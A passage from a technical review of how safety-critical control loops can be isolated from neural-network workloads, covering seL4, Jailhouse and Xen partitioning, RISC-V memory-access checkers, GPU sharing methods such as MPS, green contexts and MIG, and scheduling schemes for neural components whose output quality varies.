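The multicore date comes from seL4's *Development Roadmap*. Heiser (2026) confirms that the current proofs apply only to a single core. According to the abstracts for the seL4 (2026) summit in September, the existing multicore kernel uses one lock for the whole kernel, which can add around 50% overhead to critical operations. The proofs in progress cover a "multikernel", which runs a separate kernel on each core and doesn't need that lock.

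In August 2026, seL4 also had no verified version that could both run Linux in one partition and enforce time budgets for all of them, a combination many neural systems would need. *Verified Configurations* lists the RISC-V version with time budgets as having neither a hypervisor mode nor floating-point support. Without a hypervisor mode, it cannot run Linux in a virtual machine, which is often the only practical way to use an accelerator's driver. The 64-bit Arm version has both features, but its finished proofs do not cover time budgets.

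A proof also depends on its assumptions, and some of seL4's have turned out to be wrong. The July release notes from seL4 (2026) describe a critical bug on 32-bit Arm that could crash the whole system, even in verified versions. The kernel did not check whether a block of memory was still in use before performing cache maintenance on it. The proofs did not catch this because they model caches only abstractly and assume the maintenance operations work. A program could trigger the crash only if it had rights that systems built with seL4's standard tools do not give their components.

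The next release fixed more problems in code outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic, which develops AI models, for reporting some of them. These bugs don't undermine the proofs, but a safety case that cites the proofs needs separate evidence for each assumption behind them.

Companies are testing seL4 for mixed-criticality systems. At the September summit, Philipp Scholl of ABB, which makes control equipment for power grids and transport, reported on a trial that ran hard real-time protection functions and non-critical services on the same hardware. The design lets engineers update the non-critical software without violating the assumptions behind the certified functions, which would suit a neural network that its developers retrain often. ABB presented the work as an evaluation, with limitations and open challenges.

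### A core for each partition

Static partitioning hypervisors avoid most scheduling questions by giving each partition its own processor cores. They also fix each partition's memory and devices at start-up. Yen and colleagues used one such hypervisor, Jailhouse, in their robot design *Jiao*. Linux first starts on the whole chip. Jailhouse then takes control, leaves Linux in one partition and assigns the other cores to new partitions.

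Jailhouse enforces the division with a second set of address tables. The operating system in a partition translates a program's address into what it treats as a physical address, and the hardware translates that again using a table that Jailhouse controls. A faulty operating system can therefore damage only its own partition. Jailhouse also directs each device's interrupts to the partition that owns the device. Partitions communicate through shared memory and can send each other an interrupt when a message is ready, but Jailhouse does not check the messages.

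With this design, no other partition can take a control loop's processor time, but a core that finishes early cannot take on another partition's work. The chip also needs enough cores for all the partitions. *Jiao* runs on a chip with four Arm Cortex-A55 cores and a separate real-time core, and has three partitions. One runs Linux with perception and user applications, one runs the motor control, and a small "Safe IO Cell" can cut power to the motors and apply the brakes.

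Yen and colleagues made ten-minute recordings with and without the partition, each containing about 1.2 million messages. The control loop sends two messages per cycle, so they measured cycle length as the time from each message to the second one after it.

| Cycle timing | Control and perception share the system | Control has its own partition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
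| Deviation that 99% of cycles stay within | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| Deviation that 99.9% of cycles stay within | 101.0 µs | 13.2 µs |
| Largest deviation | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles within 10 µs of 1 ms | 91.8% | 99.7% |

The improvement appears in both typical and extreme cycles, so a few unlucky events cannot explain it. But the experiment doesn't show how much of it required a hypervisor, because Yen and colleagues did not test a third arrangement, such as a real-time version of Linux with one core reserved for control. They correctly argue that real-time Linux provides no spatial isolation, but the experiment measured only timing.

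Each recording covers about 600,000 cycles. Even if cycles were independent and conditions never changed, up to about 18 cycles an hour could exceed the largest recorded deviation, at 95% confidence. The tests also covered only one kind of workload and did not inject faults.

### Certifying Xen

A hypervisor needs its own safety evidence because the software that separates partitions must meet the highest safety level on the chip. The chip maker AMD and the developers of Xen, an open-source hypervisor, are preparing Xen for certification to ASIL D under ISO 26262 and to SIL 3, the second-highest level, under IEC 61508. ELISA Project's *The Final Phase of Xen Safety* (2026) summarises a talk in May by Stefano Stabellini of AMD. By then, safety assessors had approved the plans and sample documents in the first phase, and the team was close to completing the second phase, which carries out those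 plans.

Xen traditionally relies on a large, highly privileged virtual machine to start and manage the others, so a fault there could affect every partition. For embedded systems, Xen can instead start all the virtual machines itself at boot. A small control domain can then restart selected machines, while a separate hardware domain runs the device drivers but cannot restart those machines. Designers can also make a safety-related machine "untargetable", so that no other machine can control or monitor it.

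The team's hardest remaining task is to test all the code in the certified version. The tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the code acts only when A and B are both true, testers need one case where both are true, one where only A is false, and one where only B is false. Xen supports many processors and features that a particular car would never use, so the team has to test or remove the code for them.

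The team gives the compiler enough information to recognise code that can never run, which avoids adding hundreds of switches that would make the source code hard to maintain. In a version for AMD processors only, the compiler can drop the code for other manufacturers' chips. The linker, which assembles the final program, then removes functions that nothing calls. The coverage records still list those functions as untested, so the team wrote two tools that find the removed functions and delete their entries.

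The team also has to test how Xen responds to hardware errors. It runs Xen on QEMU, a software emulator, and injects faults such as processor error signals and corrupted registers. Engineers can repeat these tests automatically after every code change. But QEMU does not reproduce the timing of a real chip, so the tests provide little evidence about delays. Stabellini says the interference Xen must prevent includes effects on latency and performance, and that part of the safety case needs measurements on the actual hardware.

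Certification would apply to a specific configuration. A carmaker that enabled a feature the team had removed would need new evidence for it.

### Checking memory accesses by devices

A hypervisor's address tables control what processor cores can access, but not what accelerators and other devices can. *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (Cunha, Martins and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program allowed to configure a data-transfer engine can therefore use the engine to copy data to or from memory that the program itself cannot reach.

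A common remedy is to attach an identifier to every memory request and put a checker in front of the memory or device. The checker compares the identifier and address with a list of rules and blocks any request that no rule allows. This separates partitions only if their requests carry different identifiers. On NXP's S32G processors, all the Cortex-A53 cores in a cluster use the same identifiers, so a checker cannot distinguish between two partitions running on different cores in that cluster.

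RISC-V has three competing proposals for such checks:

- **RISC-V Worlds** assigns programs and devices to numbered "worlds". Early versions allow 32 worlds, and newer proposals allow 128. It can separate individual applications.
- **SmMTT** separates up to 64 domains at the level of operating systems. It keeps its permissions in a table in main memory, so a check may have to wait for memory. Cunha and colleagues left it out of their tests for this reason.
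- **IOPMP** can distinguish up to 65,535 sources of requests, but does not define how the hardware assigns their identifiers.

Cunha and colleagues built checkers for Worlds and IOPMP and added them to a chip design based on CVA6, the open-source processor that the seL4 team is also analysing. When they measured single-word transfers by a data-transfer engine, the Worlds checker always added 2 clock cycles. The IOPMP checker added 3, plus one for each group of rules it searched before the matching one, so a match in the eighth group added 10 cycles.

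Both delays are small. At 1 GHz, 1,000 transfers one after another would take 2 µs longer with the Worlds checker and 10 µs longer with the IOPMP checker in its eight-group case. Cunha and colleagues prefer Worlds because its delay never varies. An engineer who knows the IOPMP configuration can still calculate its maximum delay, so the choice of checker matters less for a safety case than having one at all. Neither checker searches tables in main memory, so both avoid the delays caused by devices competing for cached address translations.

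A checker with 16 rules added about 15% to the area of a simple single-core design. Cunha and colleagues also redesigned how the Worlds checker stores permissions. They estimate that with 64 rules and 128 worlds, the standard checker would add 19.86% to a chip's area and the new one 14.67%, but the new one lets fewer worlds share each rule.

A checker next to the memory also leaves the interconnect unprotected, because forbidden requests cross the interconnect before the checker can block them. A checker next to the accelerator would stop them earlier. But neither checker limits permitted requests, so a neural network fetching its own weights can still saturate the memory.

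### What a partition does not cover

Address tables and timers do not divide cache space or memory bandwidth, so engineers have to add controls such as cache colouring and bandwidth budgets. Partitions also share the chip's power and cooling, so a neural workload that overheats the chip may slow a control loop in another partition.

Partitions also do not ensure that messages are correct. In *Jiao*, the receiver drops a message damaged in transit and requests it again, and the robot stops safely if the damage persists. A wrong value from the sender can still get through. Yen and colleagues rate vision and inference as having a low safety impact, but this fits poorly with their own example, in which a perception network's corrupted output drives the motors. The low rating is justified only if something between the network and the motors catches every dangerous command.

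Authorized users can also make dangerous changes. Yen and colleagues rate motor settings and force limits, which robot owners adjust after delivery, as both frequently changed and critical to safety. Their design checks each new value against set bounds before the control partition applies it, and keeps the old value if the update fails. The bounds must still suit the robot's new task, and the hypervisor cannot check whether they do.

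Isolation also does not keep a safety function running when its own partition fails. If the motor control enters an endless loop, the hypervisor protects the other partitions, but the robot still has no working controller. In *Jiao*, the Safe IO Cell monitors a regular signal from the controller and shuts off the motors if the signal stops. An operator must approve the restart. The cell runs on the same chip and under the same hypervisor as the controller, so one fault could disable both, although Yen and colleagues call the cell independent. A separate circuit that cuts the power whenever the signal stops would cover that case for a robot arm, which is safe when stationary.

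Static partitioning also works best when each device belongs to a single partition. This is usually possible for a camera or a motor controller, but a chip may have only one GPU or neural accelerator, and both the driver assistance system and the cabin assistant may need it.

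## Sharing a GPU or neural accelerator

A chip with one GPU may have to run the driver-assistance network and the cabin assistant's language model at the same time. The GPU's hardware and the manufacturer's driver software control which program runs, for how long and on which parts of the GPU. The processor's timers and address tables do not control this sharing.

The cabin model can delay the driving model on the GPU, and both models can delay a control loop on a processor core by putting load on the main memory. Dividing up the GPU mainly helps the driving model.

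### How a GPU runs several programs

A GPU consists of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each with its own arithmetic units and a small cache. The SMs share a larger cache and the connection to main memory. A program gives the GPU work as kernels, which are unrelated to operating-system kernels. A GPU kernel is a function that many threads execute at once, each on different data. The threads form blocks, and each block runs on one SM.

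One inference usually takes many kernels. In Zhang and Ma's tests, a vision-language model launched about a thousand kernels for each step of text generation, and each kernel lasted 28 microseconds on average. A program puts its kernels in queues called streams. Kernels in the same stream run in order, but kernels in different streams can overlap.

Kernels from different programs normally take turns. *GCAPS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the driver on NVIDIA's Jetson computers gives each program time slices of about 1 ms. The GPU cycles through the programs that have work and ignores their operating system priorities.

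Suppose the driving model needs 10 ms of GPU time, and two other programs always have work waiting. The inference takes ten slices, and before each one the GPU may run both other programs for 1.024 ms each, which adds about 20.5 ms. Switching programs also takes time because the GPU has to save registers and flush caches. Wang and colleagues measured an average of more than 0.2 ms per switch, so 30 switches add at least another 6 ms. The 10 ms inference therefore takes about 36.5 ms, and an engineer needs to know how many programs may use the GPU to calculate this.

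Taking turns also wastes capacity, because many networks cannot use a whole GPU. In *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, Bakita and Anderson (2025) ran the object detector YOLOv2 on a desktop GPU and found that it used 40% of the streaming multiprocessors (SMs) on average and never all of them.

Several details make the delay hard to bound. According to Wang and colleagues, the GPU can interrupt a computation only between thread blocks, so a switch may have to wait for the longest block of any program, including programs with no safety requirement. NVIDIA's profiling tools do not report the switches, so a kernel that had to wait appears to run longer. NVIDIA also publishes little about its scheduling rules, so Bakita and Anderson had to work out how programs share the GPU by reading its registers, running test programs and checking patents. A new GPU or driver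 could change an undocumented rule, so engineers would have to repeat such tests.

Other neural accelerators can be even less flexible. Zou and colleagues report that most accelerators leave out the circuits for interrupting a computation, to save power and chip area. Researchers have designed accelerators that can switch to another program between network layers, but few products can do this.

### What each method reserves

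The table compares six ways to separate programs that need a GPU.

| Method | What one program gets | What it still shares | Embedded hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | The whole GPU until it releases the lock | Main memory, with the processor cores | Any GPU |
| Time slices | The whole GPU for about 1 ms at a time | GPU time and main memory | Default on Jetson |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Its own address space and a limit on how many SMs it uses | SMs, cache, memory bandwidth and some crashes | Jetson, with recent NVIDIA software |
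| Compute-unit partitioning | Particular SMs | Cache, memory bandwidth and power | Jetson Orin, among others |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | SMs and, according to NVIDIA, cache and memory bandwidth | Main memory and power | Jetson Thor, with two fixed partitions |
| Separate GPU with its own memory | All of that GPU and its memory | The processor that starts its work, and the link to it | Boards that accept an additional GPU |

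### Locks and timetables

A lock lets only one program use the GPU at a time, so other programs must wait. Some locking rules have provable limits on the wait, but the limits can be long. Suppose the cabin assistant holds the lock while its language model makes one pass, which takes 72 ms. The driving model may then wait up to 72 ms to start a 10 ms inference. If the language model has 36 layers that take equal time and releases the lock after each one, the longest wait falls to 2 ms.

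Splitting the work this way requires modifying the inference software, as Ripple does. Zhang and Ma point out that work cannot be recalled once the GPU has received it. The lock also depends on programs cooperating. A cabin assistant that ignores it, or crashes while holding it, can still delay the driving model.

NVIDIA's System Task Manager, which Zou and colleagues describe, uses a timetable instead. Engineers calculate it in advance from the tasks' run times and dependencies, and a central monitor starts each job at its set time. This resembles the fixed windows of ARINC 653 and makes timing easier to predict. However, engineers must generate a new timetable whenever a task's timing changes, such as when developers enlarge a network.

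### Priorities on the GPU

Wang and colleagues changed the Jetson driver to follow the programs' priorities. One added line of code marks the start of a program's GPU work, and another marks the end. When an important program starts, the driver takes less important ones off the list the GPU works through and puts them back afterwards.

They tested this on a Jetson Xavier NX with five real-time programs, four of which used the GPU, and two programs without real-time priority. The table shows the results for the four GPU programs, in order of priority. Each test lasted 30 seconds.

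| Time needed alone | Default driver: longest measured | Default driver: calculated bound | With priorities: longest measured | With priorities: calculated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 ms | 45.3 ms | 60 ms | 10.2 ms | 16 ms |
| 14 ms | 67.0 ms | 73.6 ms | 22.4 ms | 32 ms |
| 27 ms | 86.5 ms | 98.2 ms | 43.2 ms | 59 ms |
| 18 ms | 86.6 ms | 127.8 ms | 49.2 ms | 79 ms |

The calculated bounds make this stronger evidence than measurements alone. The analysis of a well-known locking method could not guarantee that even the highest-priority program would meet its deadline, although no program missed a deadline in the test. But the bounds hold only if no program ever runs longer than the execution times that Wang and colleagues measured and rounded up. If a safety function depended on the order of GPU work, the modified driver would also have to meet that function's integrity level, which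 would be a major task for a driver that runs inside Linux.

Changing the list took up to about 1 ms. In simulations with little GPU work, two of the older methods met more deadlines because this delay outweighed the benefit. Weaver and Bakita (2025), in *Work-in-Progress*, describe another priority scheduler, which needs no changes to the programs. It shortened the longest run of a high-priority image-classification network by 32 to 41% compared with NVIDIA's default, but this does not guarantee a maximum run time.

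If an accelerator cannot pause an inference, the system can cancel it. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026) cancel less important inferences when a hard deadline is at risk. The system discards the partial result, so the inference has to start again.

### Running programs side by side

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets kernels from several programs run at the same time by presenting the programs to the GPU as one. Each program keeps its own address space, so it cannot overwrite another's data. However, Bakita and Anderson found that when one program tries to access memory outside its own address space, the error can crash all of them. Such an error in the cabin assistant could stop the driving model, so MPS is unsuitable for separating the two, even if its timing is good.

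MPS does not reliably separate their timing either. An engineer can limit the share of the GPU that each program uses, but cannot choose which SMs it gets. Bakita and Anderson showed this with three programs, each limited to 50%. A light program spread over half of the GPU, and a heavy one filled the other half. When the third program arrived, the GPU placed it on the same half as the light one. After the heavy program finished, its half stayed idle because the two remaining programs had already reached their limits on the other half.

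Partitioning the compute units avoids this by assigning particular SMs to each program. NVIDIA introduced its version, green contexts, in CUDA 12.4. On the Orin generation, a partition needs at least four SMs and can grow in steps of two. The Jetson Orin Nano has eight SMs, so it can hold two partitions.

Bakita and Anderson built nvtaskset, a tool that partitions a GPU's SMs among programs without changing their code. Just before a program launches a kernel, the tool writes into the kernel's description which SMs may run it, and the GPU hardware enforces the restriction. This adds less than a microsecond, and engineers can resize a partition while the program runs. But nvtaskset uses MPS to run the programs together, so one program can still crash the others. Its code also runs inside each program, where a memory error could in principle alter the partition setting.

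Neither tool divides the GPU's shared cache or memory bandwidth. Researchers have divided both using page colouring, a technique also used on CPUs, after working out how each GPU model assigns addresses to its cache and memory.

### Hardware partitions on Jetson Thor

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) separates more of the hardware. In 2025, Bakita and Anderson described it as a feature of NVIDIA's top data-centre GPUs, with a few fixed partition sizes and an overhead of 6 to 15%. In 2026, NVIDIA added it to Jetson Thor, an embedded computer for robots, where it splits the GPU into two partitions. NVIDIA says each partition has dedicated compute units, cache and memory bandwidth. The larger has 12 SMs and is meant for general AI and graphics. The smaller has 8, and NVIDIA recommends it for "robotics, control, perception, or safety-critical workloads".

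This is the closest match yet to what a car or robot with one GPU needs, but the published evidence is limited. NVIDIA promises "minimal interference" in its announcement but gives no measurement or limit. The feature's manual, NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, explains how to create the partitions but gives no integrity level, timing bound or conditions for safety use, all of which a safety case would need. The manual also lists every partition with 0 gigabytes of memory, because both partitions use the chip's main memory. A cabin model could therefore use up memory that the driving model needs, unless another mechanism limits it.

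Early users have had problems with the partitions. In *Jetson Thor MIG support*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that a program on the small partition froze when it tried to connect to the GPU while a language model was running on the large one. Starting the programs in the opposite order worked. After the user killed the frozen program, the small partition stayed unusable until they deleted and recreated both partitions. NVIDIA's support staff could not reproduce the fault with a different program, but the user still saw it with the language model.

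If the fault is real, it could matter a great deal for a safety function. For example, if the driving model crashed on the small partition while the cabin assistant was running on the large one, the restarted driving model would freeze until the cabin assistant was stopped. Measuring two programs that are already running would not reveal this, so engineers also need to test crashes and restarts. Another thread, *SoC Engines Don't Work When MIG Is Enabled on Jetson Thor*, reports that other processing engines on the chip stopped working with MIG on. These are individual reports about a new release, so later software may behave differently.

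### A separate accelerator

A designer can avoid these problems by giving the driving model its own accelerator. If that accelerator is on the same chip as the GPU, the model no longer competes with the GPU's workloads for compute units, but they usually still share main memory. A separate GPU with its own memory also removes most of the competition for memory, as Zhang and Ma's server test showed. Some embedded boards, including NVIDIA's IGX T7000, support a separate GPU.

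Even with a second GPU, the driving model still needs the CPU to prepare images and start each inference, so those steps need protected CPU time. The second GPU also brings back some of the cost, heat and bulk that carmakers wanted to reduce by combining computers.

### Inference beside inference

The most detailed recent comparison of these methods is *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, which Martín, Flich and Hernández published in January 2026. They tested MPS and MIG on an A100 data-centre GPU, and MPS and green contexts on two Jetson Orin computers. They compared each with ordinary time slicing.

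They used six image-classification networks, each processing one image at a time. They first ran each network alone and raised its rate until an inference finished late. They then set the network's maximum to the highest rate at which three batches of 1,000 inferences all finished on time. For MIG and green contexts, they measured this maximum in one partition while the other was empty.

| Network | A100, whole GPU or MPS | A100, MIG partition | Orin Nano, whole GPU or MPS | Orin Nano, half the SMs |
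|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 147 per second | 123 | 134 | 79 |
| ResNet18 | 129 | 118 | 127 | 70 |
| ConvNeXt Base | 61 | 54 | 58 | 35 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95 | 76 | 58 | 36 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 52 | 52 | 33 | 18 |
| ViT-L/32 | 55 | 55 | 42 | 24 |

On the Orin Nano, networks running on half the SMs lost 38 to 45% of their maximum rate. Two partitions should therefore process more images in total than one undivided GPU, if each could keep its rate while the other was busy. For ConvNeXt Base, the total would be 70 images a second instead of 58.

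On the A100, the two largest networks reached the same maximum rate in a partition with three of the GPU's seven processing clusters as on the full GPU. Martín and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of computation in these networks, but such networks should suffer most from losing compute units. In a separate test by the same team, ConvNeXt Large's throughput rose in proportion to the number of clusters. The maximum rate depends on the slowest runs, so delays outside the GPU may have set it both in the partition and on the full GPU.

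In the isolation test, one program ran a network at its maximum rate while another ran the same network at a gradually increasing rate. Martín and colleagues counted how many of the first program's inferences finished late. They plot the results as curves but do not calculate a slowdown for each method.

On the A100, time slicing did worst with medium-sized and large networks, and MPS was much better. MIG kept late results close to zero for medium-sized networks, but some appeared with large networks at high rates. Small networks had few late results under any method.

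Green contexts did not isolate the programs on the Orin Nano, because both partitions share the board's power limit of about 20 watts. When both were busy, the board approached that limit and the GPU's clock speed repeatedly fell to about half its maximum, which slows an inference even if no other program uses its SMs. The rates measured with one partition empty therefore don't show what this board can sustain with both busy.

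To check this explanation, Martín and colleagues moved to the AGX Orin, which has 16 SMs and a 50-watt limit. They kept four SMs per program and fixed the clock at 1.02 GHz, the Nano's highest speed. The number of late results fell sharply for all networks, to a level similar to MIG on the A100, even when the competing program ran faster than its partition could handle. With four programs in four partitions, green contexts again did clearly better than time slicing for the large network.

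Martín and colleagues conclude that MIG gives the strongest isolation, that MPS is unsuitable for highly critical systems, and that green contexts are promising where power is not the limit. The comparison between the two Jetsons supports this well and shows that engineers have to treat power as a shared resource. If they fix the clock speed, it has to be one the board can sustain with every partition busy.

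The results are weaker evidence about how partitions would work beside a more demanding program. Both programs always ran the same image network, while a cabin language model may generate much more memory traffic, which green contexts do not limit. The sample is also small for a safety function. After 3,000 inferences without a late result, the chance of one could still be up to 0.1% per inference, at 95% confidence. At 58 images a second, that would mean up to about 200 late results an hour.

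### Inference beside other software

Swami's *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (April 2026) tested how consistent inference timing stays when other software loads the chip. Swami ran MobileNetV2 on the GPU and on the CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano Super, for a hypothetical medical device that needs a result every 100 ms. Each condition had ten trials of 500 inferences.

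| Load from other software | GPU: mean | Processor: mean | Processor: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 ms | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| Processor at 50% | about 10.6 ms | 57.8 ms | 115.8 ms |
| Processor at 100% | about 10.6 ms | 70.9 ms | 117.0 ms |
| Combined | 10.6 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The combined load kept the processor 75% busy, filled half the memory, used four Bluetooth connections and wrote to disk. The GPU's 99th-percentile latency stayed at 10.9 ms throughout. On the ordinary processor, the average run missed the 100 ms limit under combined load. The network's outputs hardly changed in any condition, so both versions would have passed a test of accuracy alone. This is Swami's most useful result, because it shows that a medical device that gives correct answers in the laboratory can still respond too late in use.

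The comparison is weaker evidence about the GPU itself, because the two versions also used different inference software and numerical precision. Swami acknowledges that the gap reflects all of these differences. The processor figures may also depend heavily on the set-up, since Swami and Chougule's average for the same network on an unloaded Jetson processor was almost 12 times as long.

Swami also ran up to four other neural programs on the GPU and found no effect on the inference. This is surprising because the GPU runs programs in turn, in slices of 1 ms. MobileNetV2 needs a little over 1 ms of GPU time on this type of board, so it may need two slices. If the four other programs always had work waiting, MobileNetV2 could wait about 5 ms for each slice. They probably left the GPU idle for most of the test. The memory test has a similar weakness, because it occupied up to 90% of the memory's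 capacity, which doesn't necessarily use much of its bandwidth.

A 99th percentile is also not a worst-case bound. At ten inferences a second, about 360 an hour take longer than the 99th percentile, which sets no upper limit on their execution time. The GPU figure of 10.9 ms could be a reasonable C(LO), but the experiment provides no C(HI).

### Whether the control loop is protected

In the two 2026 experiments, Martín and colleagues timed inference while other inference ran, and Swami timed it while ordinary programs ran. Neither measured how inference affects other software. If the braking software runs on a processor core, its engineers need to test whether the control loop meets its deadline while the GPU is busy.

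Steady inference times on the GPU could even indicate a problem for the control loop. Swami attributes them partly to memory bandwidth that the chip reserves for the GPU, though the experiment did not test this. Such a reservation would keep inference fast when the processor cores are busy, but could leave the cores waiting for memory when the GPU is busy.

Zhang and Ma ran the opposite test and found that GPU inference slowed their robot tasks even when the language model had few SMs. Even a small partition can therefore create enough memory traffic to delay the processor. Using fewer SMs helped only when Ripple also released the model's work in small pieces, because each gigabyte of traffic then delayed the robot tasks less.

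Ripple also had to keep adjusting to the other programs running. When Zhang and Ma started two extra memory-intensive programs, one robot task missed at most 1.0% of its deadlines on average during each disturbance. With the adjustment switched off, it missed 60.4% and 67.0%. In two one-hour runs, every 100-second window met the 2% target. Those runs are long by the standards of this research, but they do not prove that Ripple's predictions are upper bounds.

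MIG on Jetson Thor may not solve this problem either. NVIDIA says MIG divides memory bandwidth between the two GPU partitions, but the announcement doesn't mention a limit on how much bandwidth the two together can take from the processor cores. An engineer could test the effect by filling both partitions with programs that read memory continuously and timing the control loop. But the engineer would still need a limit on GPU memory traffic and a bound on how long each of the loop's memory requests can wait.

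## Scheduling neural components whose output quality varies

A neural network can finish on time and still return a poor result. Vestal gave one task several estimates of its execution time, and researchers have since applied the same idea to output quality, with one estimate for the quality a component is sure to deliver and another for the quality it usually delivers.

### Guaranteed and typical value

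In *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems*, Agrawal and colleagues treat a computation as a series of stages. One stage might count the people in an image, for example, and the next might classify them. Each stage has several possible implementations, some of them neural, and the system runs one per stage. Every implementation has three parameters:

- The guaranteed value is the least its output can be worth in any run.
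- The typical value is the least its output is worth once engineers exclude extremely unlikely cases.
- The duration is its WCET.

A stage's "value" measures how much it contributes to the goal of the whole computation. The computation is safe if the stages' values add up to at least a target, and the system should finish as early as possible while meeting that target. An earlier version of the model, in *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components* (Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues, 2020), also gave each implementation a typical duration.

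The main example has two stages and a target of 10.

| Stage | Implementation | Guaranteed value | Typical value | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | X | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| 2 | Y | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | Z | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The engineer first checks that the target is achievable at all. The feasibility test adds up the highest guaranteed value in each stage and compares the total with the target V:

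Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ ≥ V

Here vᵢⱼ is the guaranteed value of implementation j in stage i. The example passes, because 6 + 7 = 13.

If the engineer has to fix both choices in advance, three of the six combinations guarantee a value of 10. A with X takes up to 80 time units, B with X up to 60, and A with Y up to 50, so A with Y is the best fixed choice.

A system that measures the value after the first stage can often finish sooner by starting with B. If B's output is worth at least 6, the system needs at most 4 more, which Y guarantees, so the whole computation takes at most 10 + 20 = 30. If B delivers only 4 or 5, the system has to run X and may take 60 in total. Starting with A gives a narrower range of times, 40 if A reaches its typical value of 7 and 50 if it doesn't.

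Before each stage, the system checks which implementations are safe. An implementation is safe if its guaranteed value plus the highest guaranteed values of all later stages is at least the value still needed. B passes at the start because it guarantees 4 and the later stages can guarantee 7, which gives the 11 needed. When 4 units are still needed, Z fails because it guarantees only 3, although it typically delivers 6. The system uses typical values only to choose among safe implementations, so an incorrect typical value wastes time without affecting safety.

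Whether it is better to start with B depends on how often B reaches 6. If every implementation takes its full duration and A always reaches 7, starting with B is faster on average only if B reaches 6 in more than two thirds of runs. The model has no deadline. If the result were due within 55 time units, the system could not start with B, because doing so could take 60. A braking function has both a quality requirement and a deadline, so its engineers would have to add a check on the time remaining.

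Finding the best choices is NP-hard, but engineers can calculate a table of them in advance, so the system only has to look up the next step. Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on random computations with one conventional and one neural implementation per stage. Planning for the worst case took 17 to 78% longer than planning for the typical case. A simple rule, which picks the safe implementation with the highest typical value per unit of time, came within 14% of the best result. In these simulations every implementation delivered exactly its typical value, which for the neural ones was 2 to 10 times the guaranteed value. The figures therefore show the gain when typical values are accurate, and are weak evidence about real networks. Agrawal and colleagues call the evaluation very preliminary.

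### Whether a network's output has a guaranteed value

The safety argument depends on the guaranteed values. Agrawal and colleagues admit that developing methods to find such lower bounds for neural components is a major "ask", but they see no other way to use these components both safely and effectively.

The system also has to measure the value of each output at runtime. A timer can detect that a task has run for 8 ms, but there is no similar instrument for detecting that a list of pedestrians is incomplete. The network's own confidence score is a poor substitute because it can be high even when the output is wrong.

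In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) concluded that a guarantee of no failures is infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They also found no practical way to obtain tight bounds on the probability of failure. Methods that calculate approximate bounds could handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while state-of-the-art networks had millions. Much of this work proves only that small changes to an input will not change the network's output. If the network misses a pedestrian in one image, such a proof shows that it will also miss the pedestrian in similar images.

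Bensalem and colleagues propose pairing the network with a monitor that compares each decision with groups of earlier good and bad ones. They aim for a statistical guarantee, such as 99% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, but leave the last step of its derivation for future work. Because such a guarantee still allows some errors, it is weaker than the bound Agrawal and colleagues need, which must hold in every run.

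A cautious engineer could set a network's guaranteed value to zero. In the example, B would then fail the safety check, because 0 + 7 is less than 10. With a target of 7, B would pass, because X could reach the target alone. A network without a guarantee can therefore save time, but it is usable only where the other stages can reach the target without it.

### Classifiers that can answer "I don't know"

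A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". *IDK Cascades* (2017) describes classifiers that can also return "I don't know" (IDK) when their confidence is too low. A cascade runs a fast IDK classifier first and passes the input to a slower one only if the first returns IDK. In the real-time versions, the last classifier is "deterministic", meaning that it always returns a class.

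The method saves time because many inputs are easy. *Optimal Synthesis of IDK-Cascades* (Baruah, Burns and Wu, 2021) cites evidence that a tenfold increase in execution time barely improved accuracy on a considerable share of the images in a standard test set.

Suppose the deterministic classifier takes 10 time units, and an IDK classifier takes 5 and returns a class for 60% of inputs. The cascade runs the IDK classifier on every input and the deterministic classifier on the 40% it fails to classify, so its expected duration is 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9, compared with 10 for the deterministic classifier alone. However, the longest duration rises from 10 to 15. In general, putting an IDK classifier first shortens the expected duration if it takes less time than its success rate times the deterministic classifier's duration, which is 0.6 × 10 = 6 here.

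When more classifiers are available, Baruah and colleagues order them by duration divided by success rate, lowest first, and stop at the deterministic one.

| Classifier | Duration | Success rate | Duration ÷ success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 75% | 8 |
| Q | 5 | 60% | 8.33 |
| Deterministic | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| R | 3 | 20% | 15 |

The best cascade runs P, then Q, then the deterministic classifier. Its expected duration is 6 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 10 = 8.25. R is the fastest of the four, but it succeeds so rarely that it isn't worth running.

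This calculation assumes that Q still succeeds on 60% of the images that P fails on, but fog or darkness could make both fail. If Q failed on every image that P failed on, the cascade would take 6 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 9.75 on average, and leaving Q out would reduce this to 8.5. Later methods avoid the assumption by using measured probabilities for every combination of successes and failures.

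If a cascade has a hard deadline, the durations of all its classifiers must add up to no more than that deadline. Suppose the deadline is 10 and the deterministic classifier takes 6. One IDK classifier takes 2 and succeeds 40% of the time, and another takes 4 and succeeds 80% of the time. All three would take 12, so only one IDK classifier fits alongside the deterministic one. The expected duration is 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6 with the first and 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 with the second, so the second is the better choice.

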